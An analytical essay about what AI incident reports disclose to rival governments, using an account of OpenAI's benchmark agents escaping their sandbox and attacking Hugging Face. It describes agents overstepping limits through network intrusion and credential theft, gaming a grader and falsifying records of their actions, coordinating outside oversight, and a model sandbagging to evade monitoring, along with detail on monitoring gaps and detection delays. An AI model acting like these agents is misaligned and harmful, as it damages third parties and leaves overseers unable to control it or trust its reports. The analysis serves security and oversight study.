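The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) published in May. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, in a browser's JavaScript engine and in the core of the Linux operating system. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), each task gives the agent the flawed source code and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof.

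Outsiders already knew some models' scores. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), with two hours per task and safety filters off. A version of GPT-5.5 for vetted security workers scored 39.5% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

On 26 August, OpenAI added that before the incident, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, a figure no outsider could have worked out. At least one model had therefore correctly answered each of the other 700, which is 78% of the benchmark and about twice the June score. The 78% pools every model and every attempt, whereas the June score shows how one model did within set limits. A rival that wants to know what OpenAI could achieve with unlimited tries would find the pooled figure more useful.

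The 700 solved tasks may not all show hacking skill. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On that estimate, at most about 630 tasks can be solved as intended. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's models obtained some flags in other ways. The second explanation is possible because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag.

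OpenAI also reported that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another came from the 198 unsolved ones. Those tasks make up only 22% of the benchmark, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The figure shows where the agents got stuck and looked for help, not that the prototype was solving problems that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI says the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

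### How the agents behaved

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and gave each other assignments. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. Others acted as recruiters and pressed agents to volunteer if they had little computing budget left.

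METR judged that the group did things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The incident therefore shows the minimum that many cooperating agents with a shared memory can do. A rival that credited a single copy of the prototype with the whole operation would overrate it. The rival would also overlook that cooperation can make up for some of what a single agent lacks, which is perhaps the more useful finding for a competitor.

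The agents' judgement was much poorer than their technical skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the *ExploitGym* paper and believed that an automated grader would check their methods, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader.

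Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Participation was over 90% among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. A few refused on ethical grounds. Agents falsified some record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests that were easy to spot. They were usually trying to mislead the grader, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

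METR's account may overstate how capable and well coordinated the agents were. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate both. A rival's analysts would need to allow for this possible exaggeration.

### What the public already knew

On 22 July, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It argues that the ability shown in the incident should not have surprised anyone, although headlines presented it as a leap in what AI could do. Five sets of public tests had already pointed to it. AISI had found that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network, a task that would take human experts several working days. The security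 company Irregular had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real commercial products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that nobody plants a flaw in these tests or tells the model where to look. The model found several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software.

Even the misbehaviour had a small precedent in an AISI test, mentioned by Epoch AI, where a model given an accidentally impossible challenge tried to get into the testing system itself.

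If Beijing's analysts had read the same material, they were like the rival in the worked example that starts at 95%, and they learned little about the general ability from the July disclosures. The incident did prove that the ability carries over from tests to a live company with real defenders. Some people had presumably doubted this, and OpenAI pointed it out on 21 July.

Epoch AI's evidence, however, concerns models with published scores, and its article appeared before OpenAI revealed that a prototype with no published scores had done most of the work in the incident. The argument still seems sound on the broad question of whether the prototype could break into a company. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the necessary skills in tests, and OpenAI ranked the prototype higher. A rival would also expect any leading developer to have a better model in-house than the ones it sells.

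The argument is much weaker on narrower questions, such as how far ahead the prototype was and what made it better. A rival could not have learned from public benchmarks that the prototype existed, that it was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, or that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and teamwork. The disclosures were almost the only source of this information.

The size of the capability gap between the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol is still unclear. METR attributes about 95% of the activity to the prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither METR nor OpenAI says how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched. If 95% of them ran on the prototype, the split would not indicate which model was better. A more persistent model would also account for more of the activity without being more skilled.

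Public benchmark scores can mislead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how analysts first compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum. Only newer, harder tests showed a large difference in the models' ability to develop attacks.

Well-informed people also reacted differently to the incident. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the METR investigators, calls it "absolutely wild". If the surprise was about what the agents chose to do, it is compatible with Epoch AI's view, which is about what they were able to do. Even so, whoever reports an incident takes a risk by assuming that a rival expected all of this.

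### Three ways to misread an incident

The easiest mistake in reading a report is to forget the attempts that failed. Suppose a rival thinks a model is equally likely to be strong, succeeding in 30% of attempts at some kind of break-in, or weak, succeeding in 1%. The rival then learns that the model has succeeded at least once. How much this reveals about the model's strength depends on the number of independent attempts.

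| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, strong model | Chance of at least one success, weak model | Rival's new belief that the model is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 91% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

A success after a thousand attempts shows that the break-in is possible, but it no longer helps to tell a strong model from a weak one. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit the bottom row, even though OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, because the table assumes that each attempt starts afresh and these agents built on each other's work. The intrusion was closer to one very large joint attempt, and nobody has published how often such an attempt would succeed. If a notification left out the number of agents, the rival might place the intrusion in the top row.

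Weak containment can also make a model look more capable than it is. How much an escape shows about a model's ability depends on how secure the test environment was. OpenAI's models got in partly through previously unknown software flaws, which took skill to find, and partly with login credentials that people had left exposed online, which took mostly persistence to find. An official could play down the model's ability by explaining that the defences were poor, but this would reveal the weakness to the rival.

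Willingness is the hardest of the three to separate from skill, because an incident happens only when a model is both able and willing. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems while it works on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, even though its skill was the same.

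A more capable model can cause fewer incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a test in which models faced the hardest ExploitGym tasks and could cheat by attacking something out of bounds. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs. Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release announcement two days later, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and again zero for Astra, even though Astra is the better hacker. A rival that ranked American models by the incidents they caused would therefore put these two in the wrong order. A long period without incidents also wouldn't show that a country's models had stopped improving.

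Low scores aren't conclusive either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to behave this way, so it doesn't suggest that Astra's published results are false. But it is another reason to treat any observed performance as a lower bound on capability.

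### How quickly the information loses value

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 44 days after it first mentioned the model, then unnamed, and eight days after the technical report. In OpenAI's announcement, Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on web browsers, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Irregular also tested Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack on it.

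On 21 July, a rival could learn something useful from OpenAI's statement that it had a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. By 4 September, OpenAI's marketing revealed more about the best American models than the July statement had, so a rival would have learned nothing from the same sentence in a notification sent that day.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in late July that outside AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's safety rules, a model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 1 September, OpenAI gave its next product, Astra, that rating and said that no earlier model had received it. By OpenAI's own classification, the experts were wrong about the models in the incident, though the company's next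 model reached the critical level within weeks of the report.

What a report shows about model capability goes out of date as models improve, even when no particular release replaces it. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a task takes a human expert. At that rate, 4.7 months after an incident, a model that was at the frontier on the day can handle tasks only half as long as the new frontier models can, and after a year, about a sixth as long. The gap may grow faster than this, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted.

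A report also reveals less to a rival whose own laboratories have built a comparable model, because the rival already knows that such a model is possible. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, and AISI's tests give an idea of how far behind they are. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the gap on a set of 70 hacking tasks at four to five months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap was wider in simulated attacks on whole networks, where AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from November 2025.

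These averages may be too short for the hardest attacks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the most difficult levels of ExploitBench. For a country whose models have the same limits, a report describing how a more advanced model behaves could stay useful for longer than four or five months.

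Some of what OpenAI disclosed will probably stay useful longer than the scores. OpenAI hinted that training for persistence and teamwork can improve a model without making it larger, and that hint stays useful after new models appear, until competitors have tried the idea themselves. Rivals can also use the dates. OpenAI was running a model related to Astra internally on 19 July and began selling Astra 46 days later. When another American notification mentions an unfamiliar internal model, analysts in Beijing will have one example of how soon a related product might follow.

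## What a report shows about the scale of deployment

States seldom tell rivals how widely they use AI, but most incident reports contain details that help a rival estimate it. A report may give the number of systems affected, agents running, accounts banned or logs reviewed, or name the regions where a service runs. Each number sets a minimum. For example, if 40 offices have trouble with the same model, at least 40 offices use it. To estimate the total from this minimum, a rival's analysts have to know how the counted cases relate to the uncounted ones.

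They also have to know exactly what the investigators counted, because METR published several very different counts from the storage area that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

| What METR counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Files and directories in the storage area | about 20 million |
| Entries that the agents wrote as messages or parts of files | about 1.2 million |
| Complete messages and files | more than 70,000 |
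| Agents that used the board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 |

Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. That is about five actions a minute, which one fast agent could manage, so it was hard to tell from the figure that hundreds of agents were involved.

### Estimating from a known failure rate

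Suppose a rival knows that a certain fault occurs once in every two million sessions, where a session is one conversation or task. If a notification then mentions six cases, the rival can estimate that there were about 12 million sessions.

$$N \approx \frac{6}{1/2{,}000{,}000} = 12 \text{ million}$$

Six is a small count, so chance affects the estimate. If there had been 4.4 million sessions, the rival would expect 2.2 cases and would have a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more. With 26 million sessions, it would expect 13 cases, and six or fewer would be equally unlikely. The 95% range is therefore about 4.4 to 26 million sessions.

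That range accounts for chance variation in the number of cases, but not for error in the assumed failure rate. A model's failure rate depends heavily on how people run it. ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, for example, may have reduced the rate a hundredfold. If the rival had measured its rate on a model without such protections while the reporter's staff used a version with them, the true rate might be one in 200 million, and the same six cases would imply 1.2 billion sessions.

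The calculation also assumes that somebody noticed every case. If staff noticed only a quarter of them, there were 24 cases and 48 million sessions. Detection can vary a lot within one company. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use, but not in the evaluations that led to the intrusion. An investigator with access to the records can check for missing cases, but a rival reading a notification cannot. METR took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity. Its count of 1,200 is therefore probably close to complete.

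The cases must also be independent, and the 700 agents in the attack were not. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then participation rose above 90%. At a rate of one failure in two million sessions, counting 700 separate failures would imply 1.4 billion sessions, while counting the attack as one failure implies two million, with a range from about 50,000 to 11 million. An analyst would have to find out whether the six cases in the notification had a common cause before using them in an estimate.

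Readers can make a similar estimate from the number of banned accounts. If a developer normally bans one account in 10,000 for attempted hacking, 300 such bans suggest that it has three million accounts. That estimate would be too high if the incident led the developer to ban people more readily.

The method might work best on training runs, because developers sometimes publish the rate themselves. OpenAI's technical report includes charts of how often certain misbehaviour occurred during a training run that contributed to the prototype. If a later report gave the number of cases in that run, a rival could divide that number by the rate to estimate how many attempts at tasks the run contained, and so learn something about the size of OpenAI's training.

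### Estimating from serial numbers

The reference numbers on notifications can also help a rival estimate how many incidents there have been. Suppose a rival has received four reports, numbered 14, 31, 47 and 60. It can estimate the total if the reporter numbers its incidents from 1 and these four are a random selection.

There are 13 missing numbers before 14, then 16, 15 and 12 in the gaps that follow, an average of 14. It is reasonable to expect a gap of about the same size after the highest number, which gives a total of 74. With $m$ for the highest number and $k$ for the number of reports, the formula is:

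$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1 = 60 + \frac{60}{4} - 1 = 74$$

With only four reports, the total could be anywhere from 60 to about 125 at 95% confidence. But the rival now has good reason to think that the reporter has had dozens of incidents it never mentioned. If the rival also had a failure rate, it could estimate how much AI the reporter uses.

Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after its use in the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. After the war, the analysts could compare their estimates of monthly tank production with the records of the German armaments ministry.

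| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Earlier Allied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The earlier estimates, which were the combined view of American and British agencies in August 1942, were four and a half to eight times too high. The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, and the other two were within about 10%.

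A formula alone would have overestimated production, because German factories numbered tanks in blocks of 100 and often left the end of a block unused. The analysts noticed that the serial numbers they had collected clustered at the low end of each block, and they corrected for it. They also used the numbers on parts. They estimated from the mould numbers on the rubber wheels of just two Panther tanks that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

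Some of the other estimates were badly wrong. Markings on the parts of V-1 flying bombs pointed to 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept the number of finished bombs to 6,000 or fewer. The first report on V-2 rockets estimated that the Germans had made a minimum of 670. They had made 1,900, and the estimate was low because they had numbered the early test rockets in a separate series. An AI incident register could lead a rival to overestimate the scale of deployment if it includes drills and false alarms, or to underestimate it if it leaves out military incidents that the defence ministry numbers separately.

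A number in an agent's name may not be a serial number. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, taking the number from its ExploitGym task. An analyst who mistook 10841 for a serial number and put it into the formula, with $k$ equal to one, would estimate 21,681 agents. That estimate would look convincing because METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands, but the match is a coincidence.

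### From agents to computing capacity

METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that used the board, working in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, these were no more than 6% of the total. The count covers several days and several batches of agents, so it does not show how many were running at once.

A rival would have to know how much text each agent processed, and how quickly, to work out how many chips the agents needed. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. METR says that the transcripts it studied were often many millions of tokens long, and that OpenAI removed some numbers from the published report to protect its intellectual property.

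The number of agents is very weak evidence of OpenAI's total computing capacity. Suppose 30,000 agents each processed five million tokens over five days, or about 350,000 tokens a second in total. They would have needed 3,500 chips if each chip processed 100 tokens a second for this model, but only 35 if each processed 10,000. These speeds are invented, but real speeds also vary widely with model size, chip type and how many requests each chip handles at once. The figure of five million tokens is probably too high, because the agents that found the board tended to be those with the most reasoning time.

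A rival could learn more from METR's description of its own working conditions. OpenAI let the three investigators process up to 40 million tokens a minute at first, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. At the last rate, they could in principle have fed all 1,300 transcripts through GPT-5.6 Sol in about 16 minutes, if the transcripts averaged five million tokens. OpenAI evidently thought it could spare that much capacity for three visitors, although they may not have reached the limit, and a model needs less computing power to read text than to write it. METR also estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits, which a rival could divide by OpenAI's published prices to estimate how many tokens it processed. A government reviewing a draft notification could easily miss such details because they concern the investigation rather than the incident.

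A rival can infer less than it might expect from the other large number in these documents. OpenAI says it studied misbehaviour in "millions of model rollouts" from past training and evaluation, where a rollout is the record of one attempt at a task. Two million rollouts of 500 tokens each would total a billion tokens, but two million as long as the ones in the incident could total ten trillion. OpenAI did not say how many models the review covered, over what period, or what share of all rollouts it included. A rival learns that the company keeps a lot of records and was able to search them within about five weeks of discovering the incident, but it can't calculate the number of chips from this figure.

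### What a rival can already count

A rival already knows a lot about how widely commercial products are deployed. Companies often announce how many people use their chatbots. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and the power supply to each one limits how many chips can run there. If the six cases in the earlier example came from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the rival would learn nothing new from an estimate of 12 million sessions.

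Outsiders can sometimes measure an incident that the developer has not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

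A rival might try to estimate the number of agents on the wiki from its 17,000 posts, using figures from the message board. Over the whole period, the board's agents averaged about 58 messages and files each, which would put about 290 agents on the wiki. But in the three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 22 each, which would give about 760. Neither average necessarily applies to the wiki. The wiki posts are now public, so a notification that repeated their number would reveal almost nothing new.

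Internal use is much harder to see from outside. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show how the owner divides the chips between customers and research, and developers tend to describe internal use vaguely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions only "limited internal use" of a model trained for long tasks. Such wording can be accurate and still give a poor idea of scale. Only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, yet METR's data included 1,074 transcripts of the prototype's agents from a single week. A rival that judged the model's use by the number of people with access would have greatly underestimated it, and only an incident report could have corrected the estimate.

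A count would probably add most to what a rival knows about military and government use. Armed forces don't announce weekly users, so the rival may not know whether a system is in a small trial or everyday use. Twelve million sessions would be a lot for a military planning tool, though trivial for a chatbot. To estimate usage from the count, the rival might take the failure rate from a civilian version of the same model, but the estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred if the military version ran with different instructions.

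Government deployments are also smaller, so a count of affected systems may be close to the total. Suppose a notification reports that a faulty update stopped a planning assistant from working at 12 air bases. If the fault affected every copy of that version, a rival learns exactly how many bases use that version.

A report can also disclose the size of the victim's operations. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and obtained a list of about 54 server clusters from Hugging Face's access-management tool. Hugging Face therefore had at least 41 such machines, and the list of clusters may be nearly complete for the systems the tool covers. The agents also took credentials from machines in four regions, according to OpenAI's summary. If the victim had been a government ministry, a notification with the same details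 would have given a rival a fair idea of how large its computer systems were and how widely they were spread.

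## What a report shows about monitoring and speed of response

A government can leave most numbers out of a warning, but dates are harder to omit because the recipient needs to know which days of its own records to search. A rival can work out from two or three dates how long the government took to notice an incident and how quickly it then acted.

### Three intervals

Response speed consists of three intervals: the detection delay, $D$, the time to containment, $C$, and the time to notify the people affected, $N$. $C$ and $N$ both start when the responsible organisation notices the incident.

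$$D = t_{\text{noticed}} - t_{\text{started}} \qquad C = t_{\text{stopped}} - t_{\text{noticed}} \qquad N = t_{\text{told}} - t_{\text{noticed}}$$

The technical report from OpenAI gives many events to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so anyone can do the subtraction.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
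| Time to containment | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the tests, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Time to notification (Hugging Face) | Alert, 19 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | about 1 day |
| Time to notification (public) | Alert, 19 July | OpenAI's statement, 21 July | about 2 days |

The results depend on which events a reader measures between. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the intrusion on 11 July and gets about ten days for the notification. By the definition above, it took one day. Hugging Face would probably think the longer figure fairer, since it spent those days not knowing who had attacked it. The time to containment also depends on which event counts as the end. Responders began stopping the tests within six hours, but OpenAI was still finding and shutting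 down a leftover version from the prototype's family on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Leaving out the starting date would not have hidden OpenAI's detection delay for long, because the victim, Hugging Face, also published dates. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces long extracts from Hugging Face's account of 27 July. The earliest recovered action by the agents in that account was on 9 July at 02:28, so they must have reached the internet by then. That time and the time of OpenAI's alert are enough to calculate a delay of at least ten days and nine hours.

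Until August, outsiders did not know when OpenAI had noticed the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, listed the date among the remaining unknowns on 29 July. OpenAI had gone public on 21 July, so it could not have taken much more than 13 days to notice, but it could have noticed much sooner.

### The signs before 19 July

The alert of 19 July was at least the fourth sign that something was wrong.

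| Date | What drew attention | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The technical report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Traced it to agents in a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The server that held the message board had failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Found that someone had taken control of the server, took it offline and replaced it |
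| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Stopped the tests |

OpenAI took 54 days, from the first sighting to the last alert, to understand what one of its teams had seen. That isn't quite a detection delay, since the team had already noticed something. It also wasn't one continuous escape, because the new server blocked the agents' old route and they needed another to get back out on 8 July. The 11 days are therefore the better measure of how long the July escape went unnoticed.

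OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message board in early July or did not grasp its importance. Others in the company had the information, but it had not reached the people who could have connected it with other information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "knew" in late May, but this is true of only one team. A rival that thought the whole company knew might conclude that OpenAI had understood the danger and accepted it, which the report does not support.

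This distinction took three weeks to become public. On 5 August, OpenAI described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates from that talk. It records the agents reaching the internet on 26 May, but doesn't record anyone at OpenAI seeing them do it. A reader in early August would therefore have inferred that the company's monitoring had missed such activity for weeks. On 26 August, readers learned that a team had seen it almost at once, which meant the likely fault was in how staff passed on what they saw rather than in the monitoring.

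A spy would want to know whether an organisation cannot see intruders or sees them but hesitates, because that affects how soon it can improve. An organisation that cannot see them first needs new equipment and software, which may take months, while one that hesitates can improve as soon as managers change the rules.

### Two accounts of how OpenAI found out

Reports from July suggest that OpenAI learned of the attack from others. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. The sources also said that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI, and that the two companies first communicated on 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not list them.

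Later retellings made stronger claims. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, writes that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", and some online commentators say the FBI telephoned the company to report it.

The technical report agrees with Reuters about the order of events. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, and OpenAI understood its own role four days later. But the report gives a different account of what led OpenAI to realize this. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its own investigation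 had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison's list gives the same order of events.

OpenAI is the source of both versions, and it has an obvious interest in saying it found the problem itself. Still, the technical report is much more specific than the accounts it contradicts, and it includes details that embarrass the company. According to the report, OpenAI also contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Reuters' sources may not have counted this customer enquiry as the first communication about the attack. The FBI declined to comment, so its part remains unclear, but the discovery can be explained without a call from the FBI.

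OpenAI's first statement could mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that the company had detected the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 July, just after describing that attack, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had noticed agents attacking OpenAI, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to the technical report, the activity against OpenAI's systems played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own servers that Sunday, the company might have remained unaware of the break-in for longer, at least until Hugging Face's investigators followed up the server name.

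### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face noticed the activity much sooner but took longer to stop it. The agents first extracted data from its live servers on 11 July at 04:38 UTC. Their last recorded action came about two and a half days later, on 13 July at 14:14, after the company's security team had cut their network access. Tom's Hardware reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, so it must have detected the attack on 11 July or very early on 12 July.

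The two-day delay seems to have happened because the on-call staff were not alerted. Hugging Face said that an AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several weak signals and flagged the compromise. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's analysis, adds that the system did not raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says instead that nothing had connected the signals, which conflicts with Hugging Face's own description.

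By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the agents' recovered actions fell on Saturday 11 July and Sunday 12 July. Hugging Face cut the agents off on the Monday. Its disclosure then listed among its improvements that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". A rival could infer from that phrase alone that weekend cover had been poor, but would also learn that Hugging Face had fixed the problem, which makes the inference less useful to anyone planning an intrusion now.

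The recovered actions span four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but the agents spent the first part of that time on other companies' services, where Hugging Face could not have seen them. Counting from 9 July would therefore make Hugging Face look slower than it was. Hugging Face seems to have had some trouble with this itself, since *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions that the company later corrected the duration of the campaign.

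After the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside system they had used as a base. AI models helped to rebuild the timeline of the attack in hours, rather than the days the company would normally have expected. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and investigators found the rest after decoding what the agents had deliberately scrambled.

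Hugging Face used a Chinese model for this work. It first sent the logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, Forlini reports, but they refused much of the work because real attack commands set off their safeguards. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. No data went to China, but officials there learned that an American company had needed a Chinese model to respond quickly to an American accident. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. The incident gave anyone in Beijing weighing the effects of such a ban an example of how it might slow American defenders. The example is probably weaker now, because OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models.

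### What the means of detection reveals

Incident reports usually mention how somebody noticed the problem, often in a phrase such as "an internal alert" or "a customer complaint". A reader can learn more about monitoring coverage from this phrase than from the dates.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer monitors a certain test environment. The rival also thinks an outsider would be the first to notice an escape 10% of the time if the developer monitors the environment, and 80% of the time if it doesn't. If the developer's notification mentions an outsider's complaint, the rival divides the odds of monitoring by eight, which lowers its estimate from 50% to 11%. Replacing the exact dates with "in July" would not prevent this.

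OpenAI's four signs show what it was monitoring. Its tools picked up scanning of the internal network, a failed server and odd requests involving permissions, all of which security teams routinely monitor. The tools did not stop the traffic to Hugging Face or raise an effective alarm about it, and OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning did not cover these tests. A rival would conclude that OpenAI guarded its research systems much as an ordinary company guards an office network, and used its newer methods for monitoring AI elsewhere.

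The list of planned improvements is also evidence of gaps in monitoring. OpenAI says it is setting up a consistent minimum level of monitoring across its research environments, so it presumably had no such minimum before. It is also adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Most incident reports list planned improvements, because customers and regulators want to know what has changed, and readers can infer a probable gap in the old defences from each new measure.

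Insiders gave reporters similar information. According to Fox Business, four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to monitor everything. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. A rival that had read these reports in September would learn little about the monitoring gap from a later notification.

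OpenAI also disclosed response-time targets for its new system. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If those staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The total target is roughly an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a measurement of how often it meets these targets.

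OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come by about the early hours of 10 July, cutting the detection delay from eleven and a half days to roughly two. This estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done. A rival should expect the system to do worse on behaviour its designers have not seen.

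### When the recipient may be behind the incident

If the rival state or one of its companies carried out the intrusion, whoever ran it can also learn from the notification what the reporter saw and when. Governments have kept bomb damage secret in wartime for much the same reason.

An operator can draw much sharper conclusions than a bystander because it already knows the truth. It knows when the operation began, so a single date of detection gives it the exact delay. It also knows how many organisations it attacked, so it can work out monitoring coverage by division:

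$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{activity the report describes}}{\text{activity that really took place}}$$

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic said it detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and informing victims. It did not say when the campaign began, so the public could not calculate how long detection took, but the operators could. They could also compare the 30 targets with their own list to learn what share of their attacks Anthropic had detected and which methods had escaped notice. If they had attacked 90 organisations, for example, they would know that Anthropic had missed two thirds of them.

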